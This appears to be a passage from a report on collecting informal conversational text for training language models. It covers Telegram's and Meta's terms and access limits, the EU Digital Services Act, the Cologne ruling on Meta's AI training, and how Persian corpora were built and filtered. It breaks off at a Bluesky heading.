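Some datasets are no use for training a model to talk. TeleScope, for example, contains metadata for 120 million messages but not their text. Golovin and colleagues describe the Schwurbelarchiv as a collection from German conspiracy channels that includes AI transcripts of voice messages and videos. These transcripts contain spoken language, which written chats lack, and may preserve some hesitations, but a voice message is still one person talking without interruption.

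### What Telegram's terms allow

Telegram's *Terms of Service for Content Licensing* prohibits the "scraping, indexing, harvesting, aggregation or use of data" from the platform to train, fine-tune or test AI models. The terms for its client interface repeat the ban on training and fine-tuning. Telegram also forbids bots from collecting data to create large datasets, and gives the contents of public groups and channels as an example.

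Telegram added the ban to its general terms on 3 February 2026, as Duong (2026) reports in *Telegram prohibits collecting data for AI use*. Under Telegram's *Terms of Service*, the ban applies to all users, businesses and outside services, so a developer can't avoid it by exporting chats through the desktop app.

The content terms allow an exception if "all relevant users" individually give explicit, informed and continuing consent for a particular chat. If this means everyone whose words the developer uses, the developer could leave out people who refuse, but the conversations would have gaps. Suppose 60% of a group's members agree, and they are no more likely than others to reply to each other. Both writers would have agreed in only 36% of message-reply pairs between two people (0.6 × 0.6). Because consent must be continuing, a member can also withdraw it after the developer has trained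 the model.

The terms also prohibit accessing users' content except for ordinary use of the platform. The other exceptions cover apps and bots, not academic research, so a strict reading would rule out collecting chats to study misinformation. The AI clause also covers training a program to detect misinformation, since that is machine learning.

La Morgia and colleagues stated that Telegram's terms, in the versions from November 2024, had no clause against collecting public chat data. Researchers repeating this collection today couldn't rely on that argument. Golovin and colleagues used 200 accounts to get around Telegram's limit on requests per account. They released the messages' metadata under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with attribution, and they give the text to researchers on request. The licence covers their work in compiling the dataset, but it can't override Telegram's terms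 or waive the message writers' copyright.

### What members of a public group can expect

Common Sense's app review *Telegram Messenger* reports that, under Telegram's privacy policy, anything users post in public is accessible to everyone. Members of a public group therefore can't reasonably expect their messages there to be secret.

Ana knows that anyone can look into the Bus 14 group, but she probably assumes that only people interested in the bus will do so, and that they will soon forget what she wrote. A copy of the group's full history lets people search everything she has said there for years. Golovin and colleagues give this difference as one reason for concentrating on popular chats. Their choice protects people in small groups, but it also makes the collection less representative.

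Members are also unlikely to notice the collection. Telegram shows a bot and its privacy setting in the group's member list, but a program that uses an ordinary account can read a public group without joining, so it need not appear there.

People often misunderstand which messages even a visible bot can read. *Bot Among Us*, a survey of 374 people who use group chats on Telegram and four other apps, found that only 41.7% correctly identified which messages chatbots could access. Participants' concern about privacy rose sharply when they learned the answer. The survey asked about bots rather than training data, but it suggests that people can join a group without understanding who can collect its messages. If Ana reads Telegram's terms, she has reason to expect that nobody will train a model on her messages without asking her.

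### How much removing names protects them

Researchers usually replace names before they share a dataset. Golovin and colleagues hashed usernames and first and last names, replacing each with a string of characters calculated from it. They also deleted everything but the country code from phone numbers. Hashing the names prevents someone from finding a person simply by searching the dataset for their name.

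Hashing usernames offers less protection if outsiders know how to calculate the hashes, because they can hash a list of real usernames and look for matches in the dataset. Adding a key to the calculation prevents this, as long as the key stays secret.

The messages themselves can also identify people. Suppose a dataset calls Ana "user 4817" and gives the name of the group and the exact time of her question about the bus. Anyone can open the group on Telegram, find the message sent at that time and see her display name. If the dataset uses the same number for her everywhere, they can also find what she wrote in every other group it covers. Withholding the text, as Golovin and colleagues do in their public release, reveals less but doesn't prevent the match.

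Messages can show what a person is like even when their name has been removed. Trokhymovych and colleagues replaced nicknames with random identifiers in both user records and messages. They then gave a language model up to ten conversations from each person and had it write a description to use in imitating them. The description listed the languages the person used and the subjects they felt positively or negatively about. The researchers didn't try to identify anyone, but because the Telegram chats were about news and politics, such a description could reveal someone's political opinions.

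## Instagram: restricted research access and Meta's own use of posts

Instagram, Meta's photo and video platform, has about 3 billion monthly users. Its public conversations are mostly in the comments under posts. Outsiders can get almost none of these comments through Instagram's API, whereas anyone with a Telegram account can read a public group back to its first message. Researchers at approved institutions can study some of the comments in a secure computing environment, and Meta trains its own AI models on public comments.

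### Thirty hashtags a week

Until 2018, Instagram's API let approved programs search for a hashtag and read public posts that used it. Then news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users through an app. Within weeks, Facebook (now Meta) cut the API's rate limit from 5,000 requests an hour to 200 and shut off several functions ahead of schedule.

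The old hashtag search ended on 11 December 2018. In *Instagram Graph API* (2018), Pandita announced a replacement for businesses that wanted to follow public opinion of their brands. The new search limited how many hashtags a business could search each week and left out the usernames of the people who posted.

A program can now search for at most 30 different hashtags in any seven days, according to *Hashtag Search*, a page of Meta's documentation from August 2026. *Instagram limitations for hashtag feeds*, a help page from the software company Spotlight, adds that a search for recent posts goes back only 24 hours and returns at most 50 posts at a time. Another company's guide, *FAQs Instagram hashtags*, explains that the program gets each post's caption, a link and the numbers of likes and comments.

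Suppose the bus company posts a photo of the flooded road with the hashtag #route14. Ana comments "is the 14 running today?" and Ben replies "nope, road's flooded". A program that searches for the hashtag gets the caption and the number of comments, but not their text.

The bus company can read both comments through the API, because a business can retrieve the comments on its own posts. It could build a small customer-service corpus this way, much like the Twitter dialogues that Hori and Hori used. A researcher who wanted such data from a hundred companies would need each one to cooperate.

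### From CrowdTangle to the Content Library

Journalists and researchers had another tool, CrowdTangle, which Facebook bought in 2016. It tracked public posts from large Instagram accounts and Facebook pages, and users could export the results. It counted comments but didn't supply their text, so it was little use for collecting conversations. Meta closed it on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, despite protests from researchers and campaign groups.

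Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, does include comments, and Meta says the Library's API can search them along with Instagram accounts and posts. But far fewer people can use the Library.

Applicants must belong to a qualified academic or research institution, according to Meta's *Get access*, so a company developing a chatbot can't apply. CASD, a secure data centre in France, reviews the applications independently, as a social science data archive at the University of Michigan did previously. Meta's *Frequently asked questions* says that researchers anywhere can apply unless they or their institution are in a jurisdiction under US, British or EU sanctions. That probably excludes universities in Iran, even though Instagram comments are a source of text for Persian corpora.

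According to Meta, the Library covers Instagram posts from business and creator accounts, and from personal accounts that are verified or have at least 100 followers. The follower threshold used to be much higher. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, measured how much each threshold would leave out. They ran a test account that mostly viewed political posts during the 2024 US election campaign, recorded everything Instagram's Explore feed recommended, and checked how many followers each post's author had.

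| Minimum followers | When the threshold applied | Recommended posts below it |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Until November 2024 | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | From November 2024 | 11.5% |
| 100 | From November 2025 | 2.5% |

Coverage of posts like these is now nearly complete. The last row may overstate the loss, because Bekavac and Mayer applied the thresholds to every account, whereas Meta now exempts business, creator and verified accounts. But Explore favours posts that are already attracting attention, so a random sample of public posts would probably include many more from people with fewer than 100 followers. Those posts may be closer to ordinary conversation.

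The threshold applies to the account that posts, so a comment from someone with 20 followers can presumably appear in the Library if it is under a post that the Library covers.

### Why the text stays inside

Engadget's *Meta’s Content Library provides researchers with digital ‘clean room’ for data access* reported at the launch that the Library prohibited the export of data. Researchers can now download posts from accounts that are verified or have at least 25,000 followers, but this is of little use for building a conversational corpus. Bekavac and Mayer found that about half of the posts in their feed came from accounts below that size, and the downloads include captions but not the comments underneath.

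Meta does not permit downloading Instagram data from the Library's API "by any means". Researchers have to analyse it in the secure environment. Bekavac and Mayer write that code often needs approval there, the choice of software is limited, and reviewers check results before researchers can export them.

If a team trained a model inside the environment and asked to export only the model, reviewers would have reason to refuse, because the model might have memorised some of the comments.

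The quotas are another obstacle. A research team can make at most 1,000 queries and retrieve at most 500,000 comments in any seven days. At that rate, collecting 3.7 billion comments, the number Henderson and colleagues took from their Reddit database, would take about 142 years. One post in Bekavac and Mayer's test had 3.2 million comments, enough to use up the quota for more than six weeks.

Researchers also can't share a corpus as a list of identifiers, as they did with tweets. The Library gives each post an identifier that differs from Instagram's own and is useless outside the Library. Researchers can't look up a post by its web address either, so Bekavac and Mayer had to match their recorded posts to the Library's copies through searches and manual checks.

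Meta periodically sends researchers lists of content that is no longer available, and researchers must delete their copies and certify that they have done so. As with rehydrated tweets, this gives people some control over their posts, but a second team can't repeat a study on exactly the same text.

The Library's API also omits some information that would help in cleaning a corpus. For one Instagram post, it returned 100 data fields, while the browser received 236. The names of some missing fields suggest that Instagram uses them to flag AI-generated content.

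### A European right of access

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, gives researchers a right to data, so their access doesn't depend on a platform's goodwill. This right applies to services with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the European Commission has designated about 25 of them. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that Reddit joined the list in August 2026.

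Article 40 of the DSA provides two kinds of access:

| | Publicly accessible data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Comments that anyone can read | Records of which posts the platform recommended |
| Who can apply | Researchers independent of commercial interests, including those at nonprofits | Researchers at research organisations who pass official vetting |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator where the platform is based, which is Ireland for Meta |

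The detailed rules for non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*.

Both kinds of access are only for research on systemic risks in the EU, though vetted researchers can also study how well platforms reduce those risks. Peers summarises the risks as including the spread of illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, public security, public health and children.

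### Whether a language corpus could qualify

A chatbot company fails the first test because it has a commercial interest. A university building an open dialogue model may pass that test but fail the next one, because it wants the comments to teach a model how people talk, and a shortage of casual text isn't a risk the platform creates.

The case is stronger if researchers need the corpus to study a risk. Suppose linguists suspect that Instagram's moderation software wrongly removes comments in Maltese because it was trained on too little of the language. They would need a large collection of Maltese comments to test this. The DSA covers harms to rights, including discrimination and limits on free expression, so the linguists could reasonably argue that they qualify. But they would have to show that they needed that much text, and they couldn't reuse it for a general chatbot.

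Researchers might still have difficulty persuading the platform to give them access. Bekavac and Mayer cite a Commission report which found that platforms had rejected applications because the research didn't contribute exclusively to understanding systemic risks.

Meta's policy is broader than the law on this point. In slides presenting the Library, Meta promised "no restrictions on research topic" and no review of publications. A linguist interested only in slang could therefore apply for access to the Library without relying on Article 40. She could count abbreviations and publish the results, but she couldn't release the comments.

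### Enforcement in late 2026

X is the only one of the three companies that the Commission has fined over researcher access. The €120 million fine, issued in December 2025, also covered X's advertising database and blue checkmarks. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that X then agreed to give eligible researchers free access to public data, process applications faster and stop prohibiting those researchers from scraping. The Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit it. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 after clarifying several points, and X has six months to carry it out.

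X is still challenging the fine in court. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government is joining the challenge.

The cases against Meta and TikTok are less advanced. The European Commission provisionally found that both had denied researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta replied that it complied with the law and had already changed its data tools, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. TikTok argued that loosening its safeguards could conflict with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. About two weeks after the finding, Meta lowered the Library's follower threshold to 100.

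On 30 November 2026, the European Commission closed part of its case against Meta in return for binding promises. *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* covers how users report posts and appeal against moderation, not researcher access. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) also mentions two decisions to end parts of the investigation but does not give their subject.

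*Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) lists the issues still under investigation. One is the lack of an effective tool for monitoring elections and public debate in real time, which goes back to the closure of CrowdTangle. The list doesn't include the provisional finding on access to public data, so the status of that finding is unclear. There seems to have been no final decision against Meta or TikTok on researcher access.

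### Scraping public pages

Some people who can't get comments through official channels scrape them. *Building Language Models for various channels of social media* describes a student project that did this because the official interfaces were too limited and no ready-made dataset was available. The students used a program that controlled a web browser to copy posts and comments about news. They collected 4.06 million sequences of text from Twitter, 1.14 million from Facebook and only 138,000 from Instagram.

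Their cleaning removed much of what makes comments informal. They deleted emoji, expanded abbreviations such as "2gethr" and dropped text that mixed languages. One check accepted only the basic English character set, so a comment containing "café" would have failed it.

Meta has tried to stop commercial scraping in court. In January 2023 it sued Bright Data, which X also sued later that year, for collecting data from Facebook and Instagram. Bright Data had accounts on both services and had therefore accepted their terms. A year later, Judge Edward Chen of the federal court in San Francisco ruled for Bright Data on the contract claim. He held that the terms governed people's use of their accounts and didn't forbid scraping public pages while logged out. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped pages behind a login, and it dropped the rest of the case in February 2024.

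The ruling is of limited help to corpus builders. Instagram shows logged-out visitors only a little before asking them to sign in, and most long comment threads are visible only after that. Chen was also interpreting one contract, and Meta has since rewritten its Facebook terms to forbid automated collection whether or not the collector is logged in. He didn't decide whether scraping infringed the commenters' copyright or privacy. In Europe, a scraper also needs a legal basis under the GDPR to collect personal data, even from public pages.

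### Meta's training on public posts

Meta does not need any of these routes because it already has the comments on its servers. In September 2024, a Meta executive told an Australian Senate inquiry that the company had trained AI on public posts by Australian adults going back to 2007.

Meta announced in spring 2024 that it would start using public posts and comments in the EU for AI training on 26 June. noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed complaints in 11 countries. The Irish Data Protection Commission, Meta's main privacy regulator in the EU, asked the company to wait, and Meta paused the plan on 14 June.

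Meta tried again in April 2025 and began training on 27 May. It uses public posts and comments by adults, along with what people type to its chatbot, Meta AI, but says it excludes private messages to friends and family. It notified users beforehand and gave them an online form to object.

Meta relies on legitimate interest instead of asking for consent. This GDPR ground allows a company to process personal data if it passes three tests. The company must be pursuing a lawful interest, it must need the data for that purpose, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

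People can object to processing on this legal basis. The GDPR lets a company require reasons related to the person's situation and refuse the objection if it has compelling grounds, but Meta accepts objections that give no reasons. An objection applies only to future training.

### The Cologne ruling

A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training before it began. The court applied the three tests and refused on 23 May 2025.

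It accepted that developing AI was a legitimate interest and that Meta had no less intrusive way to do it that was equally effective. In balancing the two sides, it gave weight to several facts. The posts were already public, and search engines could find many of them. Meta said that it removed direct identifiers such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. Users could also object or make their posts private before training started.

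Sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions, was harder to justify because the GDPR normally forbids its use. The law makes an exception for facts that people have clearly made public about themselves, but not for facts they post about others. For those, the court used an approach from cases about search engines. It held that the ban takes effect when the person concerned asks for the information to be removed, since Meta wasn't looking for sensitive facts about particular people.

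noyb considers this too lenient. It points out that in 2023 the EU's highest court refused to let Meta rely on legitimate interest for personalised advertising, and it argues that training a general AI system is even more intrusive. Meta, in its view, should have to ask people to opt in. In a survey of 1,000 German users that noyb commissioned in 2025, only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI.

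noyb also argues that Meta could learn European languages well enough if only 10% of its users agreed. That is more convincing for separate posts than for conversations. By the same calculation as for Telegram groups, both writers would have consented in only about 1% of comment-reply pairs. Meta has so many comments that 1% might still be enough, but the people who agreed could write differently from everyone else.

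The Cologne decision came from urgent proceedings, in which a court examines a case quickly and provisionally. It still led Hamburg's data protection authority, which had been considering its own order against Meta, to drop the plan a few days later. In August 2025 another German court, in Schleswig-Holstein, rejected a Dutch foundation's request to stop the training. It found that the matter wasn't urgent because the foundation had waited too long, so it didn't have to decide whether the training was lawful.

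The Irish regulator let the training go ahead but told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards were working. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop AI, while keeping the right to object.

### People in other people's posts

An objection covers only what a person has posted. Meta says it may still use information about someone who has objected if she appears in another user's photo or another user mentions her in a post or caption.

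Suppose Ana comments on the bus company's photo, "Ben's in hospital again so he can't drive us, is the 14 running?" Ben has filed an objection, but the comment belongs to Ana, who hasn't, so Meta can train on a sentence about Ben's health. Deleting his Instagram account wouldn't change that, and the same could happen to someone who never had one.

Under the Cologne court's reasoning, Ben can require Meta to stop using the information. Meta has a separate form for people whose details appear in this way, but it asks them for evidence, such as an AI response that revealed those details. Ben may never see Ana's comment, and a model may be trained on it without ever repeating it.

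Removing his surname may not hide who he is, since his neighbours know which Ben drives them when the bus doesn't run.

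## Persian: one language collected from all four sources

Researchers have collected casual Persian from film subtitles, Twitter, Telegram and Instagram, often combining several of these in one corpus. They need such sources even more than developers working in English, because casual Persian differs from formal Persian in its words and grammar, and most Persian text available for training is formal. Bourbour Hosseinbeigi, Taherinezhad and colleagues (2025), who built the 72.9-billion-token *Matina* corpus, report that web pages and books contain very little colloquial language.

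### Two ways of writing the same sentence

Iranians call the informal style *shekaste-nevisi*, or "broken writing", because it shortens many words. The examples below, in Latin letters, come from *Developing an Informal-Formal Persian Corpus* (Tajalli, Kalantari and Shamsfard, 2023).

| Informal | Formal | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ye hendune vardâr | yek hendavâne bardâr | Take a watermelon |
| raftam madrese | be madrese raftam | I went to school |
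| sib qermezâ | sibhâ-ye qermez | Red apples |

Every word changes in the first example. In the second, the informal version drops *be* ("to") and puts the verb first instead of last. In the third, the plural ending moves from the noun to the adjective. About half of the informal sentences in the corpus needed changes to their grammar as well as their words.

Shortened words can also be ambiguous. *Formality Style Transfer in Persian* (Falakaflaki and Shamsfard, 2024) gives the example of *khunam*, which can mean "my house" or "my blood". The same confusion appears in *LSCP* (Abdi Khojasteh, Ansari and Bohlouli, 2020), a collection of 27 million Persian tweets with translations. One tweet's English translation is "When will I get your blood?", while its German and Italian translations are questions about coming to the person's house.

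Tools built for formal Persian work less well on casual text. In *Informal Persian Universal Dependency Treebank*, Kabiri, Karimi and Surdeanu (2022) trained two parsers (programs that analyse the grammar of a sentence) on formal Persian and tested them on informal sentences. The parsers did worst on constructions specific to the informal style.

### Finding informal sentences

*TeleCrowd* (Masoumi, Salehi and colleagues, 2020) scraped Telegram for six months and Twitter for three, collecting about 1.3 million messages from Telegram channels and groups and 1.3 million tweets. It also included 12,000 product reviews from the online shop Digikala. The researchers picked 500 informal sentences from this material by hand.

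They then turned the rewriting into a game, run by a Telegram bot. Players could write a formal version of a sentence or vote on someone else's. A sentence could have up to four versions at a time, and a version disappeared if its score fell too low. In 28 days, players submitted 2,700 versions and 21,000 votes. The only payment was a $40 prize for the top player.

To check the results, Masoumi and colleagues compared the winning versions with rewrites by four experts. The winning versions scored 0.54 out of 1 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. But a sentence can score well on BLEU without any rewriting, because formal and informal Persian share many words. In *Automatic Standardization of Colloquial Persian*, Rasooli, Bakhtyari and colleagues (2020) found that unchanged colloquial sentences scored 0.464 on their test set, and their best system scored 0.628.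 The test sets differ, but TeleCrowd's 0.54 is weak evidence that the players rewrote the sentences well.

Tajalli and colleagues relied on linguists instead. They gathered about 640,000 candidate sentences, standardised the characters, and gave them to teams who chose or wrote 50,014 informal sentences and added a formal version of each.

| Source | Candidates | Final corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and forums | 293,426 | 26,014 |
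| Films and plays | 179,290 | 3,282 |
| Books | 124,130 | 1,984 |
| Blogs | 26,146 | 2,400 |
| Instagram | 9,625 | 4,747 |
| Twitter | 7,000 | 5,308 |
| Messaging apps | Not listed | 2,751 |
| Written by the linguists | None | 3,528 |

Films and plays supplied 28% of the candidates but less than 7% of the finished corpus. Instagram and Twitter together supplied under 3% of the candidates but 20% of the corpus. The paper describes the 179,290 sentences of film material as coming from six subtitles and scripts. At the OpenSubtitles average of about 1,100 sentences per Persian file, they would fill more than 150 files, so "six" probably refers to collections rather than single films.

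When the linguists noticed an informal pattern, they often searched for more examples and added tens or hundreds of them. This helps a program learn rare patterns, but the corpus therefore can't show how often Iranians use each one. The linguists corrected unusual spelling mistakes and kept common ones, along with the repeated vowels that people type for emphasis.

In *naab*, Sabouri, Rahmati and colleagues (2022) wanted instead to build a large corpus for pretraining, but most of the Persian text they could find was formal. To add casual language, they extracted text from a list of Telegram channels about sport, news, jokes, films and other subjects, and included the tweets from LSCP.

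| Part of naab | Million words | Share of corpus | Words per paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian NLP, mostly web pages and news | 7,619 | 50.9% | 573 |
| OSCAR, filtered web pages | 4,193 | 28.0% | 70 |
| AGP, a company's collection from websites and social media | 2,777 | 18.6% | 20 |
| LSCP tweets | 269 | 1.8% | 18 |
| Telegram channels | 100 | 0.7% | 15 |

Telegram and LSCP together make up only 2.5% of the corpus, too little to offset much of the formal text. The Telegram text also contains no replies from subscribers, because it comes from channels rather than groups. AGP may contribute more casual language, but Sabouri and colleagues describe it only as a mixture of formal and informal paragraphs.

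The cleaning script keeps Persian letters, some Arabic ones and a few punctuation marks. It replaces Arabic characters that look like Persian ones with their Persian equivalents, so that a model doesn't treat two spellings of a word as different words. It also removes emoji and any English in Latin letters, both of which are common in casual posts. Finally, it drops lines shorter than a chosen number of words.

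### What a length rule does to a chat

Tajalli and colleagues kept crawled sentences of 26 to 40 words with at least four informal words. Requiring informal words makes sense for a corpus of informal language, but the length requirement conflicts with Sabouri and colleagues' finding that most informal texts are shorter than formal ones.

Suppose Ana and her neighbours discuss the bus in Persian, and someone else posts a long complaint in the same group. A word counts as informal in the table if its formal spelling differs.

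| Message | Meaning | Words | Informal words | Passes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chahârdah emruz miâd? | Is the 14 coming today? | 3 | 1 | No |
| na, khiâbuno âb gerefte | No, the street's flooded | 4 | 1 | No |
| pas piâde miram | Walking then | 3 | 1 | No |
| mâl-e man dah daqiqe pish umad | Mine came ten minutes ago | 6 | 1 | No |
| (a complaint about the bus company) | | 30 | 6 | Yes |

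The rule keeps the complaint and discards the whole conversation. Removing the length limit wouldn't help, because none of the short messages has four informal words. A rule based on proportion would work better. If at least a fifth of the words had to be informal, the first three messages and the complaint would pass.

A minimum length also damages the exchange. With a five-word minimum, a script like naab's would keep "mine came ten minutes ago" and the complaint, but remove the question that explains what came. Abdi Khojasteh and colleagues had already removed tweets with few words from LSCP, and noted that this left relatively long sentences.

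The finished corpus of Tajalli and colleagues is less skewed than their rule alone would make it. Its informal sentences average only 11.4 words, so the linguists must have shortened many candidates or found shorter sentences elsewhere. But anyone who applied the same rule without linguists to choose the final sentences would get almost no chat.

For the large Matina collection, Bourbour Hosseinbeigi and colleagues gathered tweets and messages from public channels and groups on Telegram and Eitaa, an Iranian messaging app. They filtered out the shorter messages, which they found were mostly replies and often had little substance or contained inappropriate language. After all the filtering, 27.5% of the social media documents remained, and removing duplicates cut this to 1.6%.

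Their deduplication ignored numbers and dates because many posts differed only in the price of gold or another product. This makes sense for price lists, but it can treat two people's reports of when their buses came as copies of each other. The project collected social media for its informal language but discarded most of the conversation. The surviving documents average 352 tokens, far longer than a typical chat message, and make up about 3% of Matina.

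### Persian subtitles and their translators

Subtitles are an obvious source of short exchanges, but far fewer are available in Persian than in English. Lison and Tiedemann counted 7.4 million Persian sentences and 337 million English ones in the 2016 edition of OpenSubtitles, a ratio of 1 to 46. Part of the gap comes from repetition, since English has about twice as many subtitle files per film or episode. The edition covers 4,400 films and episodes in Persian and 106,000 in English, a ratio of 1 to 24.

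The Persian subtitles contain 44.3 million tokens, less than half the word count of naab's small Telegram collection. Their sentences average six tokens, short enough to resemble chat. Fewer than a quarter of them could reach the 26-word minimum.

Most of this text is probably translated, because Iranians rarely need Persian subtitles to watch an Iranian film. The published totals don't show how many of the 4,400 titles were originally in Persian. Even if one in ten were Iranian, a developer who used the corpus's metadata to keep only those would have about 4.4 million tokens, assuming they were of average length.

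Translation matters more in Persian than in many languages because the translator has to choose between the two styles. "I'm going" could become the colloquial *miram* or the formal *miravam*, and the English doesn't make clear which. A model trained on these subtitles learns how subtitlers think film characters should sound in Persian, which may differ from how Iranians talk to each other.

### Instagram comments with English words

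Casual Persian also contains English words, which naab's cleaning script can remove. *PERCEPT* (Kalhor, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) presents a corpus of 6,800 Persian tweets, Instagram comments and Digikala reviews, each with at least one English word in Latin or Persian letters. Mixing languages in this way is called code-mixing. For example, *finish shod* ("it finished") combines the English "finish" with the Persian for "became". If someone types "finish" in Latin letters, naab's script deletes it and leaves only "became".

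The 1,463 Instagram comments came from three existing datasets, which contain about 116,000 comments in total, rather than from Instagram's restricted interfaces. The researchers removed offensive comments and used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to find and label the English words. In a sample of 150 texts from all three platforms, Gemini found these words with an F1 score of 90.8% against human labels.

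About 60% of the English words on Instagram were nouns. After adjusting for length, Kalhor and colleagues found more than one English word in 10% of the Instagram comments, compared with 27% of the tweets. The comparison is imperfect because they found 1,173 of the tweets by searching for common English words. That search also excluded replies, so few of the added tweets are turns in a conversation.

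The corpus also leaves out some of the most familiar English words in Persian, because the researchers told Gemini to ignore established loanwords, as well as platform terms such as "story" and "live" when people write them in Persian letters. This suits a study of code-mixing, but a developer who wants ordinary Instagram comments would need the much larger datasets it was drawn from.

### What the projects say about permission

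As far as the published descriptions show, none of these corpora was collected with the consent of the people whose posts it contains. TeleCrowd's players chose to take part, but the paper doesn't discuss the people who wrote the messages. Tajalli and colleagues don't discuss permission either, and they don't specify whether the 2,751 sentences in their corpus from messaging apps came from public groups or private chats.

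On the dataset page for *naab*, the Sharif Speech and Language Processing Lab takes no responsibility for personal information in the corpus, saying that it mostly compiles earlier collections, but offers to remove anything that people report. The lab also shuffled parts of the text so that "possible conversations" would reveal less. Shuffling gives people some protection, but it doesn't remove names or phone numbers within a paragraph, and it destroys any exchanges that a chatbot developer might have used.

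The page's metadata lists the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but its licensing section contains only "mit?". The question mark is reasonable because, although the company that collected AGP agreed to publish it, the people who wrote the posts may not have.

PERCEPT's researchers were more careful with the datasets they reused. They downloaded public ones, requested others from their owners, and kept the original restrictions on use. They also replaced usernames and links with placeholders.

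### Whether informal text improves Persian models

Blogs are another source of informal Persian. In *FaBERT*, Masumi, Majd and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on 20 million blog posts. They compared it with ParsBERT, an earlier model trained on texts such as news, novels and scientific writing, and with XLM-R, a model for 100 languages. The table gives accuracy for irony and F1 scores for the other tests.

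| Test | ParsBERT | XLM-R | FaBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in tweets | 81.1 | 79.5 | 82.2 |
| Finding names in news | 91.2 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Recognising irony in tweets | 71.1 | 75.5 | 74.8 |
| Matching questions, some of them informal | 77.6 | 79.7 | 82.6 |
| Reasoning about university exam questions | 82.5 | 83.5 | 84.5 |

FaBERT's lead over ParsBERT in finding names is larger for tweets than for news, as one would expect if informal training text helped. But FaBERT also does better than ParsBERT on exam questions, which are formal, and XLM-R is better than FaBERT at recognising irony. The models also differ in their tokenizers, cleaning and amount of training text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of informal language.

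*Exa-PSD* (Ghaderi, Sarbaziazad and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained from scratch on 50 million Persian tweets. It scored 79.9 on classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral, compared with 78.4 for ParsBERT, which has twice as many layers. With only 1,000 test tweets, the difference could be due to chance. Ghaderi and colleagues warn that collecting tweets this way may no longer be feasible. At X's current price, 50 million posts would cost $250,000.

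The clearest use for paired sentences is formality transfer, or rewriting informal text in the formal style. Falakaflaki and Shamsfard used 80% of the pairs from Tajalli and colleagues to train rewriting models based on FaBERT and ParsBERT, and the rest to test them. They also tested Hazm, a Persian language toolkit that converts words by fixed rules. The scores below are out of 100.

| Method | BLEU | Informal words converted correctly | Combined style and grammar |
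|---|---|---|---|
| Hazm's rules | 36.7 | 66.7 | 51.6 |
| Model based on ParsBERT | 65.8 | 82.5 | 75.4 |
| Model based on FaBERT | 70.7 | 81.1 | 75.8 |

Both trained models did far better than the rules, which reorder sentences poorly. The pretraining text made less difference. FaBERT, which was pretrained on blogs, had a clearly higher BLEU score, but ParsBERT converted slightly more of the informal words correctly, and their combined scores were almost equal.

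In an earlier experiment with the same corpus, training had a much smaller advantage over rules. Tajalli and colleagues report BLEU scores of 81.7 for a trained model and 79.7 for rules on sentences of 15 to 25 words. The results therefore seem to depend heavily on the test sentences and the set of rules.

It is also unclear how well these models handle short messages. In Falakaflaki and Shamsfard's tables, the FaBERT model has a BLEU score of 66.2 on short sentences and 79.4 on long ones, but they write that it does better on short ones. Swapped labels could explain the contradiction.

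When Rasooli and colleagues used their converter to make colloquial Persian training data more formal, English-to-Persian translation improved by 0.8 points on the 100-point BLEU scale on the test set. Because the gain came from formalising the data, it is no evidence that a chatbot would benefit. None of these experiments tested whether a model gave better replies in a Persian conversation.

### Who is missing

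Iran blocked Twitter in 2009, Telegram in 2018 and Instagram in 2022. Millions of Iranians still use these platforms through software that gets around the blocks, but people who can't or won't use it are missing from corpora collected from these platforms. Matina covers some of them because it includes text from Eitaa, which works without such software.

Emigrants don't face the blocks, so they may be overrepresented. Suppose 5% of Iranian Persian speakers live abroad and can all reach Twitter, while only 20% of those in Iran can. Emigrants would then make up 21% of the people able to post (0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2)). A filter for Persian tweets can't separate them from people in Iran, and someone who has lived in Toronto for 20 years may use different slang and more English than someone in Tehran.

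The choice of topics and accounts narrows the corpora further. All 7,000 candidate tweets collected by Tajalli and colleagues were about the coronavirus. LSCP started from chosen users and added their followers, so people with no connection to those users could not be included. The Telegram text in naab depends on which channels the researchers thought to list.

Regional speech is the easiest to lose because cleaning programs can mistake it for errors. Masumi and colleagues filtered out blog posts with "excessive use of local dialects", along with misspelled posts and posts in other languages. Tajalli and colleagues aimed to cover the typical informal language of Iranians, which leaves out Persian speakers in Afghanistan and Tajikistan. Tajiks mostly write in Cyrillic, so naab's cleaning program would delete their words even if someone had collected them.

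## Bluesky: an open interface and users who objected

Anyone can collect posts for free from Bluesky, a platform for short public posts, as researchers once could from Twitter. People rarely find out that someone has copied their posts into a training corpus, but Bluesky users did in November 2024, and their protests led the collector to withdraw the dataset within a day. Many Bluesky users had left X because it trained AI on their writing, according to *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web*.

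### The withdrawn dataset and its successors

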